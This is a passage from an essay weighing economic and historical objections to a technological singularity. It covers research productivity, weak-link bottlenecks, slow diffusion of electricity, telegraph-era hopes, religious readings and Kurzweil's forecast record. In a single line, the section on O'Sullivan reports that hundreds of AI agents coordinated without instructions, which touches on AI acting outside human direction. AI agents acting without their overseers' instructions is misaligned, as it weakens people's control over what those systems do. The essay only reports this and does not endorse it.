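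Their best-known example is Moore's law. Doubling chip density every two years now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. According to The Register's *Boffins fear we might be running out of ideas* (2017), this means research productivity here has fallen by about 6.8 per cent a year. The economists also found declines in medicine and agriculture. NBER's *Bang for the R&D Buck Is in a Long, Steady Decline* (2017) summarises their conclusion that a steady rate of growth requires ever more resources for research.

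If the number of researchers stops rising and the past pattern continues, progress in chip density will keep slowing but never stop. At 6.8 per cent a year, each doubling has needed about 15 per cent more research than the one before. A growing staff can keep the doublings to two years. With a fixed staff, the first takes two years, the second 2.3, the third 2.6 and the tenth about seven. Ten doublings then take roughly 40 years instead of 20.

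The supply of human researchers cannot grow for ever. On these figures, an economy that relies on them should therefore grow more slowly in the long run, which is nearly the opposite of a singularity.

A reply in Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* questions the word "harder". Twenty-five doublings make chips about 32 million times as dense, and the next doubling adds as much density as all the earlier ones together, so it is hardly surprising that it takes more people than the first. The reply is fair to the researchers, who are achieving far more in absolute terms than their predecessors. But the problem for growth remains, because economists measure growth in percentages, and the same percentage still needs more people.

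A stronger reply uses the same figures. Suppose AI systems did all the research on chips, and chips twice as dense could run twice as many of these systems. Each doubling of density would need 15 per cent more research than the last, but twice as many researchers would be doing it, so it would take about 0.57 times as long. In the earlier model of AI research, this is an r of about 5, far above the threshold of 1. Ideas can therefore get harder to find every year and still cause an explosion, provided that each discovery adds enough research capacity.

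Computing is unusual because its advances can directly increase the amount of research. Better chips can run more AI researchers, whereas better wheat can add researchers only by making society richer. Falling research productivity is therefore a better argument against an explosion in farming or medicine alone than against one that begins in computing and spreads. Even in computing, though, denser chips need new factories, which take years to build.

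If companies can copy AI researchers cheaply, their number could grow much faster than 7 per cent a year, which would more than make up for the decline in chip research. But people may still have to do some of the work. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, notes that computers invert matrices very quickly, but humans still decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test. A million AI assistants would be of limited use to a laboratory that had to wait for one professor to choose among their proposals.

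### An economy as fast as its slowest task

The professor is an example of a bottleneck. The economist William Baumol explained in the 1960s why bottlenecks matter more as other work becomes more efficient. A haircut takes about as long as it did in 1960, but a barber's wages have to keep up with what he could earn elsewhere. As factories become more productive and pay more, haircuts become more expensive relative to factory goods. If people keep buying haircuts, more of their spending goes to work that improves slowly, and growth in the whole economy slows towards the rate at which that work improves.

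Overall growth can also rise if people respond to cheaper goods by spending more on them in total, because spending then moves towards the fast-improving industries. Nordhaus checked which effect was stronger, using American spending on 89 kinds of goods and services since 1929. The goods whose prices fell fastest had a slightly declining share of spending, as Baumol had expected, but the shift slowed growth by only about 0.1 percentage points a year. Information technology was a partial exception, because its share of spending had risen.

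A small formula shows how a bottleneck works in production:

output = 1 / (0.5/x + 0.5/y)

Here x might be the amount of paperwork a hospital completes and y the amount of nursing. Both start at 1, so output is 1. AI then takes over the paperwork, and the clerks either leave or retrain as nurses. If they all retrain, y rises to 2.

| Paperwork (x) | Output if the clerks leave (y = 1) | Output if the clerks become nurses (y = 2) |
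|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.3 |
| 2 | 1.3 | 2 |
| 10 | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| 100 | 1.98 | 3.9 |
| unlimited | 2 | 4 |

Unlimited paperwork only doubles the hospital's output, and most of that gain comes from the first tenfold increase. Retraining the clerks adds as much again. Much of the benefit of automation therefore depends on how easily people can move to the work that remains.

The elasticity of substitution in this formula is 0.5. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, choose an even lower value, 0.3, for the tasks that make up the American economy. They call such tasks weak links, because a chain is only as strong as its weakest link. In their model, total output stays finite even when the supply of some tasks is unlimited.

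Computers are one piece of their evidence. A chip now has about 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s, yet computers' share of income in American business has fallen since 2000, from about 4.3 per cent to 3.0. Computing became so cheap that it did not become a large part of the economy even when it was used everywhere. The formula gives the same pattern. When x rises from 1 to 10 and y stays at 1, paperwork's share of the hospital's budget falls from 50 to 9 per cent.

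Jones and Tonetti also estimate how much automation has contributed to past growth. When a firm first automates a task, it gains almost nothing, because it switches when the machine and the worker cost the same. The gain comes later, since machines have improved at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people. If American firms had automated no new tasks after 1950 but their machines had still improved at the historical rate, 87 per cent of the productivity growth up to 2023 would not have happened.

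Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT's Deep Research which tasks firms had automated and when, a step they call "heroic". The 87 per cent may therefore be far from the true figure. If it is roughly right, it partly supports the optimists, because growth then depends on how many new tasks machines take over, and general-purpose AI might take over new tasks unusually fast.

Growth speeds up in both main scenarios of Jones and Tonetti's model, because automation produces more ideas and those ideas lead to more automation. If AI continues the historical pattern, growth reaches only 2.5 per cent a year by 2075. If the whole economy automates as fast as the computer industry has, income becomes infinite in about 2060, at which point the model fails. Jones and Tonetti describe even this explosion as slow, and it happens only when machines take over the last weak links.

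In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, a reply to an earlier version, Coey (2026) thinks the two camps disagree largely because economists see weak links as a serious constraint, while people at AI companies expect large effects within decades or even years. In *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), Bayesian Investor praises Jones for taking powerful AI seriously but expects automation to arrive sooner, and forecasts growth of at least 30 per cent by 2040, compared with 13 per cent in the fastest scenario from Jones and Tonetti. Even 13 per cent would be several times faster than any growth the United States has sustained, so the disagreement between these faster forecasts is about how much growth would accelerate.

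### When the last bottleneck goes

Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones had already combined the bottleneck argument with the economic case for explosive growth in 2019. As Jones and Tonetti summarise their work, bottlenecks may limit how much automation raises growth, but growth could become explosive if AI fully automated the production of both goods and ideas.

Growth could accelerate if machines replaced workers, because people could then produce every input to the economy. Suppose machines worth $100 make $40 of goods a year after repairs, without workers. Their owners consume $30 and spend $10 on more machines, so the stock of machines and its output grow by 10 per cent a year. If an invention lets the same machines make $80, and the owners still reinvest a quarter, growth rises to 20 per cent. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab explains that growth would be constant if technology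 stood still, and faster than exponential as soon as it improved.

This also weakens the second objection. If ideas become harder to find, output per machine rises more slowly, but the growth rate still rises as long as output per machine does. The same investment has less effect in today's economy, because a new lorry is of little use without a driver.

Davidson's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021) connects this to the old loop between output and population, which ended when families became smaller. AI that could replace workers would let society accumulate labour again, and Davidson uses this argument to assess the chance of growth above 30 per cent a year by 2100. Jones and Tonetti group him with Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, who reviewed the arguments in 2023, and the research organisation Epoch AI, which published a model in 2025, as writers who stress the possibility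 of an explosion. Jones and Tonetti think this work establishes what is possible in theory, and that their own contribution is to measure how fast automation has progressed.

Nordhaus uses aircraft to show that full automation can have very different consequences from nearly full automation, even when the technical difference between them looks small. If an airline goes from two pilots per aircraft to one, output per pilot doubles, but if it goes from one to none, output per pilot becomes infinite.

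But how much growth could there be before the last task goes? The hospital formula can be extended to any number of equally important tasks. Start from an economy in which people do everything, let machines do some share of the tasks without limit, and spread the workers evenly over the rest. Output then rises by the following multiples:

| Tasks that machines do | Elasticity 0.3 | Elasticity 0.5 | Elasticity 0.7 |
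|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 2.7 | 4 | 10 |
| 90 per cent | 27 | 100 | 2,150 |
| 99 per cent | 720 | 10,000 | 4.6 million |
| All | no ceiling | no ceiling | no ceiling |

Economists and AI optimists disagree about two parameters in this table, one of which is the elasticity between tasks. Jones and Tonetti cite studies that put the elasticity between capital and labour at 0.3 to 0.7, and argue that the elasticity between tasks must be lower still. Nordhaus put the elasticity between capital and labour close to 1. In the table, with 90 per cent of tasks automated, increasing the elasticity between tasks from 0.3 to 0.7 raises the ceiling about eightyfold.

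The other is the share of tasks that AI can do, which matters more because once AI can replace people in every task, the elasticity between tasks no longer sets a ceiling. Speed matters too, since a 27-fold increase over a century is growth of about 3.4 per cent a year, which would be good but not unprecedented. Over twenty years it is about 18 per cent a year, almost Nordhaus's threshold for a singularity. So someone who thinks machines will take over 90 per cent of the work within a generation can accept every weak link in the model and still expect something like an explosion.

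History is only a limited guide to which tasks will be left for people. Machines have tended to be good at what people find hard, such as arithmetic and chess, and bad at what people find easy, such as walking and handling things. This pattern, Moravec's paradox, suggests that nursing, plumbing and care of the elderly may be among the last tasks to be automated. AI can design a better pipe long before a robot can fit one under an old sink. Customers may also insist on a human judge or nurse, however capable the machine, in which case that task remains a weak link for as long as they are willing to pay for it.

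People may also invent new tasks as machines take over old ones. Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo modelled this as a race in which innovation keeps creating more complex work that people do better than machines. Nordhaus replies that a true superintelligence would win the race, because it would also take over the work of automating tasks. The reply is sound if such a system exists, but it assumes that machines fully replace people, which Acemoglu and Restrepo do not assume.

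Physical resources might become the bottleneck once labour no longer is. Nordhaus is not very worried about this. The ENIAC, an early electronic computer, used about 55 watts for each calculation per second, whereas a desktop computer of the 2010s could do ten trillion calculations per second on 75 watts. If other industries could cut their use of energy and materials in the same way, it would be a long time before resources held back growth. But computing is the most favourable example available. Storing a bit of information takes far less material than it used to, but a house still has to be large enough to live in, and lifting its roof into place takes a minimum amount of energy.

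### Small gains so far

The fourth objection is that AI has so far added little to productivity. Acemoglu estimated in 2024 that AI would raise productivity growth by less than 0.1 percentage points a year over the following decade. Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of his empirical choices and estimated 0.7 points. After ten years, productivity would be at most about 1 per cent higher on Acemoglu's estimate and about 7 per cent higher on theirs.

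AI can greatly speed up one task and still have a small effect on the economy. Suppose it lets programmers write code in half the time. If they spend 40 per cent of their day writing code, it saves them 20 per cent of their time. If programmers earn 2 per cent of all wages, the economy makes a one-off saving of 0.4 per cent of its labour costs. For a large effect, AI would have to help with many more kinds of work, or with much more of each job.

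Even the higher estimate is far from a singularity. Adding 0.7 percentage points to annual growth of 2 per cent would cut the time output takes to double from 35 years to 26. The gap between the two estimates still matters a lot for wages and taxes. Acemoglu's figure was also a useful corrective to claims that chatbots would transform the economy within a few years.

But both estimates date from 2024, before AI agents wrote most of the code at a leading AI company, and they cover only a decade, so they do not limit what AI might add later. By 2026 growth economists had moved on to arguing about how automation could speed up further automation. Small gains now do not settle that argument. In Jones and Tonetti's slower scenario, growth is still only 2.5 per cent after half a century, even though the feedback loop operates throughout.

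Some gains from AI may also appear only after firms have reorganised around it. Businesses took years or decades to learn how to use steam and electricity. This explanation is plausible, but it can be used to excuse any disappointing figure, so anyone who relies on it should say how many more years of ordinary growth would change their mind. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Kurzweilomics Revisited* reports that Kurzweil, who had expected accelerating technology to speed up the economy, conceded in 2024 that there was a "productivity puzzle".

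Companies are betting heavily on large gains. The five largest American technology firms invested $380 billion in 2025, and forecasters expected roughly twice as much in 2026. In *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, Wachter and Wachter argue that the firms risk bankruptcy unless their profits grow to match this spending. They calculate that the investment makes sense if a boom would multiply productivity in the AI sector by about 2.7. If the firms are acting sensibly, they must believe this, but they could be wrong. Even if productivity in the AI sector did nearly triple, weak links could keep growth elsewhere close to normal.

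### A global brain without a boom

The economic objections apply differently to the collective version of the singularity, which need not predict faster growth. Bostrom's collective superintelligence has to outperform present systems in many fields, and it could do so without making anything that people buy. National accounts record what Wikipedia spends on servers and staff, but not what its readers learn. The Stanford lab hopes to include such free benefits in a later version of its tracker. If society were becoming more intelligent mainly through shared knowledge, ordinary growth figures might miss much of the change, and Nordhaus's tests would be using the wrong data.

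Heylighen can only partly rely on this reply, because he predicted greater wealth, along with automatic deliveries and cheaper coordination. Cheaper coordination should raise output per hour even if the encyclopaedia is free. Two decades of unremarkable productivity growth are therefore some evidence against his version. They are weaker evidence against a forecast that spans half a century, and hardly any evidence against a version that makes no economic claims.

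The difficulty of finding ideas is a more serious problem for the collective view. If each advance in knowledge takes more minds than the last, connecting the eight billion people already alive gives a large but one-time gain. After that, the collective needs more members or better ones. In the mixed society that Evans and colleagues describe, companies can meet this need by adding AI agents by the billion. The older idea of a network of people has no comparable solution, especially once the population starts to shrink.

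Weak links limit a collective too, but they need not prevent it from becoming superintelligent. An intelligence explosion needs a loop that keeps speeding up, and a single slow task can stop that acceleration. A collective only has to pass a fixed threshold to count as superintelligent, and a society that could solve twenty-seven times as many scientific problems might pass it even if people still did a tenth of the work. The outcome would then depend on which tasks were left to people. For example, if agents wrote a thousand proposed laws a day and a parliament could read only one, the country might be no better governed than before.

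Small productivity gains are also compatible with a slow collective transition, but they are no reason to expect one. At an ordinary growth rate of 2 per cent a year, an economy's output becomes about 2.7 times as large in fifty years, and almost nobody would call that larger economy a new kind of mind.

Jones also sees a danger in weak links that matters particularly to a closely connected society. Weak links delay the benefits of AI, because nearly every task must improve before output can grow much faster, but they may let harm come sooner, because an attacker has to break only one link. He gives the example of someone using an AI system with superhuman programming skills to hack the financial system or a virology laboratory. Heylighen expected tighter connections to make such shocks spread faster and hoped that a global brain would learn to respond in time, but if Jones is right, the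 shocks could come well before a global brain develops.

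## What historians object, and the replies

Historians point out that people expected earlier networks to unite humanity and were mostly disappointed. The inventions that did change the world usually took decades to do it. The singularity also looks a lot like an older religious hope that the world is about to be transformed and that those who understand this in time will be saved. Each of these objections has some merit, but they count against some versions of the singularity much more than others.

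### What preachers expected of the telegraph

In early August 1858, ships finished laying the first telegraph cable across the Atlantic. The Times of London wrote that nothing since Columbus had enlarged human activity so much, and Field put the remark on the title page of *The Story of the Atlantic Telegraph*. According to American Heritage's *1858 One Hundred And Twenty-five Years Ago*, ministers preached joyful sermons that month on a verse from the Psalms about a line that has "gone out through all the earth".

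The Boston minister Ezra Gannett preached about something very like a global brain. He thought the telegraph would turn the world into a great assembly where everyone could see and hear everyone else, and would excite "the brain and heart of the world". He expected its most remarkable effect to be "a practical unity of the human race". He reasoned that nations were hostile because they were strangers, so regular conversation would end their hostility.

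| What Gannett expected | What followed |
|---|---|
| People who talk every day cannot hate one another | Britain and Germany exchanged telegrams until they went to war in 1914 |
| No government can monopolise the telegraph | Britain cut Germany's undersea cables within hours of entering that war |
| The telegraph will belong to the people | In 1866 the shortest message across the Atlantic cost about $100, more than most workers earned in a month |
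| China and Africa will no longer be isolated | Cables reached both within about thirty years, largely to serve European trade and empires |

The cable barely worked. Queen Victoria's greeting to the American president was 98 words long and took about 16 hours to send, and the cable failed within weeks. Engineers completed a lasting connection in 1866. Four years later, Otto von Bismarck shortened a telegram about a meeting between the Prussian king and the French ambassador so that it read like an insult, and gave it to the newspapers. France declared war within a week.

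Before the transatlantic telegraph cable opened in 1866, news of cotton prices took a week or more to cross the ocean by steamship. The economist Claudia Steinwender found that once the cable was working, prices in New York and Liverpool moved closer together and trade grew. This is good evidence for Heylighen's claim that a network can coordinate people through prices without anyone directing them, but it isn't evidence that people who trade with one another will stop fighting.

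Gannett expected learning and freedom to spread, but he doubted that virtue would, because people often use knowledge badly. According to American Heritage, Thoreau had been even less impressed, suspecting that the two countries would have no more news for each other than Maine had for Texas.

### Dams, radio and the early web

In *Communication as Culture* (1989), Carey and his co-author John Quirk trace the same hope through a century and a half of American writing. Before the Civil War, the essayist Ralph Waldo Emerson wrote that telegraphs and steam were "reducing the earth to a brain". In the 1870s the economist Henry Charles Carey compared society to an electric battery, to which each person contributes a pair of plates. A century later the media theorist Marshall McLuhan thought computers promised universal understanding, like the miracle of Pentecost.

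Carey and Quirk's main example is the Tennessee Valley Authority, a government corporation that built dams and sold cheap electricity from the 1930s. Steam power had drawn industry into large factories because a steam engine has to be close to the machines it drives. Electricity can travel to a small workshop, so President Roosevelt expected it to spread industry out again and revive local life. In Carey and Quirk's view, the authority instead became an ordinary bureaucracy, and electronic technology generally concentrated power in large companies and government agencies.

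This usefully counters Heylighen's expectation that easier communication will flatten hierarchies. But Carey and Quirk also argue from examples, and they judge the dams a little too harshly. The share of American farms with electricity rose from about one in ten in the mid-1930s to about nine in ten by the early 1950s. In *From Here to Banality*, Mosco (2002) quotes a Tennessee farmer who told his church in the 1940s that the greatest thing on earth was the love of God, and the next greatest was electricity in the home.

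Mosco found much the same promises about radio. Guglielmo Marconi, who helped invent it, called it the only force that offered any hope of permanent world peace. The *New Republic* praised it for removing the middlemen between politicians and voters, and enthusiasts expected every home to become an extension of Harvard. In 1927 the same magazine complained that radio "turns to propaganda as easily as the aeroplane turns to bombing". Politicians did get direct access to listeners, but Hitler used this as much as Roosevelt did.

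In a review of Mosco's book *The Digital Sublime*, Wegenstein lists the three myths Mosco found in writing about the web: the end of history, the end of geography and the end of politics. Mosco thinks each generation believes such things because it has forgotten what the previous one believed about its own inventions.

Mosco was writing just after the dot-com crash, which he took as confirmation of his view. American telecommunications companies had cut 500,000 jobs, many families saw no reason to pay for a fast connection, and few respectable businesses apart from eBay and Amazon made money online. Twenty years later, most American homes had broadband and Amazon was one of the largest companies in the world. Mosco was right about the myths, since the web still hasn't ended war, borders or politics, but he was too quick to judge the technology by the crash.

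Some of the old predictions were also remarkably accurate. Heylighen quotes the Belgian bibliographer Paul Otlet, who in 1935 imagined people calling up any text they wanted on their own screens from their armchairs. Wells expected a similar store of knowledge to bring world peace. Predictions like his, about how people will behave once they have new machines, have a far worse record than predictions like Otlet's about what the machines will do.

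The precedents therefore weaken the hope that a global brain would be benevolent more than the claim that it could become very capable, which is all that Bostrom's definition requires. Earlier networks also only carried messages between people, while the agents that Evans and colleagues describe would do some of the thinking. The telegraph's failure to unite its users is thus fairly weak evidence about such agents.

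### Forty years to electrify a factory

Another objection is that the important changes come gradually, after the excitement about an invention has faded, as people find uses for it. In a passage from *The Digital Sublime* quoted by the Institute for the Future, Mosco argues that technologies become important forces for change only once they are banal. An essay in Communications of the ACM criticizes writers for having described the computer's "impact" for decades as if it were an asteroid heading for a swamp full of dinosaurs.

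The economic historian Paul David gave the classic case in "The Dynamo and the Computer" (1990). Thomas Edison's companies opened their first public generating stations in London and New York in 1882. In 1899 electric motors still provided less than 5 per cent of the mechanical power in American factories, and only 3 per cent of American homes had electric light. Motors did not provide half of factory power until about 1920.

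A steam-powered factory had one large engine that turned a long overhead shaft, and belts ran from the shaft to each machine. At first, owners who bought electric motors often just replaced the engine and kept the shafts and belts, which saved some fuel but changed little else. The larger gains came when engineers gave each machine its own motor. Managers could then arrange machines in the order of the work instead of along a shaft, put them in cheaper single-storey buildings, and stop one without stopping the rest.

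All this required new factories, and owners had good reason to wait until the old ones wore out. In the 1920s, once many had rebuilt, annual productivity growth in American manufacturing rose by about five percentage points. David statistically linked roughly half of that increase to the spread of electric motors. An economist looking for the effects of electricity in 1900 would have found almost none, but would have been wrong to conclude that electricity didn't matter.

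The historian David Edgerton goes further in *The Shock of the Old* (2006), arguing that historians focus too much on when people invented things and too little on what they used. The German army that invaded the Soviet Union in 1941, famous for its tanks, also took more than half a million horses. Edgerton also wants historians to compare an invention with the next best alternative. The economist Robert Fogel did this for railways in 1964, and estimated that without them American output in 1890 would have been less than 5 per cent lower, because canals and wagons could have carried most of the freight.

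Fogel's result is a reason to doubt inferences about AI's importance from how many people use it. But the comparison with railways is limited, because a railway could not design a better railway. Even a very useful one could not start the self-improvement loop that an intelligence explosion needs.

### Is AI a normal technology?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor applied this history to AI in their essay "AI as Normal Technology" (April 2025). They call AI "normal" because they see it as a tool that people can keep under control, and one that will spread through society much as electricity and the internet did. They think it could be as important as either, but expect the change to take decades.

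They separate steps that people often treat as one: researchers invent a better method, companies turn it into products, and people and organisations adopt the products and change how they work. Each step has its own speed. A new model might pass a medical examination on the day of its release, but a hospital would still have to test it on its own patients, retrain staff and decide who is responsible for mistakes. The more dangerous an error would be, the longer this takes.

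Narayanan and Kapoor clarified in a follow-up guide in September 2025 that "normal" did not mean small or predictable. That November they published a list of points on which they agreed with the team behind AI 2027, a scenario in which AI takes over its own development within a few years. Both sides accepted that AI would behave like a normal technology until it could do essentially everything people can, and that such a system would not be normal if it arrived soon. This narrows the dispute a good deal. The history of electricity then describes the years before such a system, and whether one will arrive soon is a separate question.

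AI adoption has been much faster than David's history would suggest. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and reported 800 million weekly users by October 2025. Companies have been slower. In US Census Bureau surveys, under 4 per cent of firms said in autumn 2023 that they used AI to produce goods or services, and about 9 per cent said so in mid-2025. Even that is faster than the spread of electric motors, which took 17 years to reach 5 per cent of factory power, although using a chatbot for invoices is not comparable with rebuilding a factory.

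AI could spread faster than electricity because most of the equipment was already in place, with people reaching ChatGPT through phones and computers they owned. The number of users is also a poor measure of how much they have changed their work, since someone who asks for a recipe once a week counts the same as a programmer who uses AI all day. The Stanford tracker's national figures for July 2026 showed no break in productivity growth, which is about what Narayanan and Kapoor would expect.

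Adoption has been faster at the AI companies themselves. If AI had followed the timetable of factory motors from 2022, it would be doing half of the work in about 2060. At Anthropic, by the company's own count, the share of code written by AI rose from less than 5 per cent to 80 per cent by 2026. These companies are well placed to adopt AI quickly, since they understand the tool and can usually test code before anyone relies on it.

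Slow diffusion is a strong objection to the sudden, society-wide change that a collective superintelligence would involve. It is a weaker objection to an intelligence explosion, because AI research has been among the fastest fields to adopt AI. An explosion could begin there before most hospitals were using AI.

### The rapture of the nerds

Many critics think the singularity is really a religious idea. The science-fiction writer Ken MacLeod popularized a joke that calls it the rapture for nerds, referring to the belief that Jesus will carry the faithful up to heaven before the end of the world.

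The historian David Noble makes the most ambitious version of the argument in *The Religion of Technology* (1997). He argues that in about the ninth century, some Christian thinkers began to treat the practical arts as a way to recover the perfection that Adam lost in Eden. He traces this idea from medieval monks through Francis Bacon and the Freemasons to the engineers who built nuclear weapons, spacecraft and AI. On his account, modern technologists inherited the hope of transcendence even when they no longer held the Christian faith.

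In *Apocalyptic AI* (2010), Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, compares popular books by Kurzweil and the roboticist Hans Moravec with ancient Jewish and Christian apocalypses. The ancient writers felt trapped in a corrupt world, expected a new one soon, and believed the faithful would enter it in purified bodies. Kurzweil and Moravec are frustrated by slow, mortal bodies, expect machines to transform the world, and hope to live on as software. Geraci also argues that such promises bring researchers prestige and money.

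The pattern fits some versions of the singularity better than others. It fits Teilhard best, since he was a priest who said that humanity was converging on God. It also fits Kurzweil's hope of living for ever quite well. But Chalmers offers no salvation and lists the ways his argument could fail, and Good was mainly worried about survival. Heylighen, unlike most prophets, said in advance that several failed predictions would be reason to abandon his model.

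Even if a prediction fits a religious story perfectly, it may still be true. In 1931 Georges Lemaître, a Catholic priest, proposed that the universe had expanded from a single "primeval atom". Some physicists distrusted the theory partly because it sounded like Genesis, though Lemaître's religion was no evidence for or against it. In the 1960s astronomers detected the faint radiation that an early hot universe should have left behind, and most doubters accepted the theory.

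The origin of a belief matters when someone offers the belief itself as evidence. If thousands of engineers expect a singularity because the idea of escaping death comforts them, their agreement should persuade nobody, but their arguments still need an answer. In *The Doom Nexus*, Niall Ferguson (2025) calls his fellow historian Yuval Noah Harari a "prophet of the End Times" for his warnings about AI, but his actual complaint is that Harari's scholarship is shallow. Readers could check that charge, but calling Harari a prophet does not support it.

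### Who gains from the prediction

*The Politics Of Superintelligence*, published in December 2025, focuses more on power than on theology. O'Sullivan, who wrote it and teaches digital humanities at University College Cork, argues that predicting superintelligence serves the companies trying to build it. He says their leaders warn that it could destroy humanity, then present themselves as the only people responsible enough to build it first. The warning attracts investment and makes ordinary regulation seem trivial.

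He calls the result the "manufacture of inevitability". Investors put money into AI because superintelligence seems close, researchers follow the money, and governments put off regulation to avoid handicapping their own companies. Meanwhile, he says, politicians neglect people AI already harms, such as warehouse workers whose every movement is tracked by software and moderators who watch violent videos all day to train filters.

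O'Sullivan's best evidence is what happened at OpenAI in November 2023. The board, which was supposed to put humanity's interests first, dismissed Sam Altman because it doubted his candour. Employees threatened to leave, Microsoft offered to hire them, and Altman was back within days. O'Sullivan concludes that profit prevailed over the talk of saving humanity as soon as the two conflicted.

This is a good reason to distrust companies when they describe their own importance, but it is not evidence about whether superintelligence is possible. If anything, O'Sullivan's account suggests that superintelligence is more likely, because spending hundreds of billions of dollars on a goal should improve the chance of reaching it. Company profits also can't explain why Good and Vinge made the prediction decades before there was a market for it, or why Yudkowsky, who helped to popularise it, now wants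 companies to stop.

O'Sullivan also attributes to von Neumann the idea of machines that improve their own design, but Ulam's sentence does not contain it. His contrast between real and hypothetical harms has weakened since he wrote, because in July 2026 hundreds of AI agents coordinated without instructions. That was far from superintelligence, but it actually happened.

His practical proposals don't depend on any of this. He wants citizens' assemblies to decide on controversial uses of AI, the public or cooperatives to own some computing power, and developers to show that a system is safe before they release it. People who expect a singularity could support all three. He also admires Indigenous organisations in Canada and New Zealand that treat data as a collective resource, an approach close to Last's plan for a global commons. He and Last both deny that the future is inevitable and want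 a wider group of people to choose it.

### A historian who expects a transformation

Large changes do happen, despite all these false alarms. Farming and industry transformed almost everything about how people lived. But people can live through the start of such a change without noticing it. Adam Smith published *The Wealth of Nations* in 1776, during the early Industrial Revolution, and did not foresee what the revolution would become.

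Ian Morris, an archaeologist and historian at Stanford, thinks another change of this size is likely within a century. He came to this view almost by accident while writing *Why the West Rules—For Now* (2010), for which he built an index of social development that includes energy use and the size of the largest city. In a 2023 interview with 80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation, he said the index rose by about 900 points between the last ice age and today. If it keeps growing at the recent rate, it will reach about 5,000 in a hundred years.

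Morris finds it hard to believe that human beings as we know them could survive so much change, but the numbers alone don't support his conclusion. Going from 900 to 5,000 in a century takes growth of only about 1.7 per cent a year, with no acceleration. The Western score had already risen more than fivefold in the twentieth century, from about 170 in 1900, and people in 2000 were still recognisably the same creatures as their great-grandparents.

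Morris has a better argument from farming. Hunter-gatherers could not have made their economy thirty times larger by hunting and gathering thirty times as much, because there were not enough animals and plants, so they had to start living in a completely different way. He thinks we face a similar choice, since the world cannot supply thirty times as much of the resources we use now. He expects either a transformation or a catastrophe, which would most likely be a nuclear war, rather than a future like the one in *The Jetsons*, where people have personal spaceships but are otherwise unchanged. The argument is persuasive about the need for new sources of energy and materials, but it is less clear why they would have to come with a new kind of mind.

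The example of farming should also trouble anyone who hopes for a benevolent collective. As Morris describes it, foragers lived in small bands with little hierarchy, and farming brought hard labour in the fields, new diseases, chiefs and eventually kings. Society became far more capable, but many of its members probably became worse off. Farming also took about five thousand years to spread from the Middle East to Britain, so a real break in history need not be sudden.

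Morris warns against assuming that tomorrow will be like today with a story about a turkey. A farmer feeds it every morning, so it stops worrying, until he kills it for Thanksgiving. Morris concludes that we should study long-term trends and what drives them. But the turkey could not have foreseen its death from a record of its meals, however long. Morris partly accepts this and points out that development has sometimes stagnated or fallen for centuries.

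Few of Morris's colleagues have followed him. At their kindest, most say that his work interests the public in history but isn't quite serious. Since the nineteenth century, professional historians have prided themselves on working from documents, and there are none from the future. Morris thinks this worry is fair, and adds that historians who advised governments have often been badly wrong. He would rather find ways to test projections than refuse to make any.

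He has changed his mind about which singularity to expect. In 2010 he suggested that by 2100 people in rich countries might have their brains "networked like—or into—a giant computer", which is close to Turchin's global superbeing. By 2023 he doubted that humans and machines would merge, because a machine intelligence might not want to share its existence with us. His interviewer, Rob Wiblin, compared a merger to building an aeroplane out of birds, which would only get in the way once engineers knew how to make wings and engines.

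That is a serious objection to joining brains and computers directly. It matters less for the version proposed by Evans and colleagues, in which humans and agents would work together without sharing a mind. But their version needs people to remain useful to the whole, and the history of the horse gives reason to doubt that they will. Horses were still pulling the German army's guns in 1941, sixty years after engineers had begun to build motor cars, but armies eventually stopped needing horses.

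## How singularity forecasts have fared, and what forecasters expect now

Some predictions about the singularity are now old enough to check. Forecasters judge a prediction right or wrong by its resolution criteria, which are observable conditions fixed in advance. Most singularity predictions are more specific than "Computers will transform society," which has no such criteria, but less specific than "An AI system will win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025," which has a date and an event that either happens or doesn't.

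### Vinge, Kurzweil and the fifteen-to-twenty-five-year habit

In 1965, Good wrote that somebody would probably build an ultraintelligent machine before the end of the twentieth century, but nobody did. Vinge wrote more cautiously in 1993 that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He was right about 2005, and 2030 has not yet passed.

Vinge gave no probabilities, so we have to assume some. Suppose "surprised" means a 10 per cent chance of an arrival before 2005 and 10 per cent after 2030, with the other 80 per cent spread evenly over the 26 years between. At the end of 2026, four of those years remain, which account for about 12 percentage points, compared with 10 for a later arrival. Someone who believed Vinge in 1993 and has since learned only that the event hasn't happened would then give it about a 55 per cent chance of happening by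 the end of 2030. His forecast has therefore held up reasonably well, though mostly because the window was so wide.

He also wrote that people would have the technological means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years. That period ended in 2023, but it is hard to say whether the forecast came true, because he did not explain how to tell that the means existed before someone had used them.

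Kurzweil made far more checkable predictions. His 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* lists what the world would be like in 2009, in 2019 and later. His score depends remarkably on who does the marking:

| Who graded | Which predictions | Share judged right |
|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil himself | 147 predictions, mostly for 2009 | 86% |
| Volunteers recruited by Stuart Armstrong | The 2009 list | About 42% |
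| Volunteers recruited by Armstrong | The 2019 list | About 24% |
| Dan Luu | The 2019 list | 7% |

Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford, asked volunteers to do the grading so that the result would not depend on his opinion of Kurzweil. Luu, a software engineer, graded Kurzweil in 2022 as part of a review of several futurists. The gap between their grades comes partly from the target year. Kurzweil's predictions did worse at twenty years than at ten, and Armstrong's volunteers judged more than half of his predictions for 2019 plainly false.

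The rest comes from how they graded predictions that were vague or half right. Kurzweil wrote that by 2019 keyboards would be rare and people would mostly use computers by speaking and gesturing. People do talk to their phones and swipe at them, but keyboards are still everywhere. Armstrong's volunteers could call such a prediction "weakly true" or "weakly false", whereas a strict grader would mark it wrong. Honest graders can therefore give the same predictions very different scores. Suppose that of ten predictions two are clearly right, three are half right and five are wrong. The score is 20 per cent if half-right predictions get no marks, 35 per cent if they get half a mark each and 50 per cent if they get a full mark each.

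None of these assessments tests Kurzweil's prediction of a singularity in 2045, but they suggest that he expects new technology to displace old habits sooner than it does. His date of 2029 for human-level AI looked eccentric in 1999 but now looks fairly ordinary.

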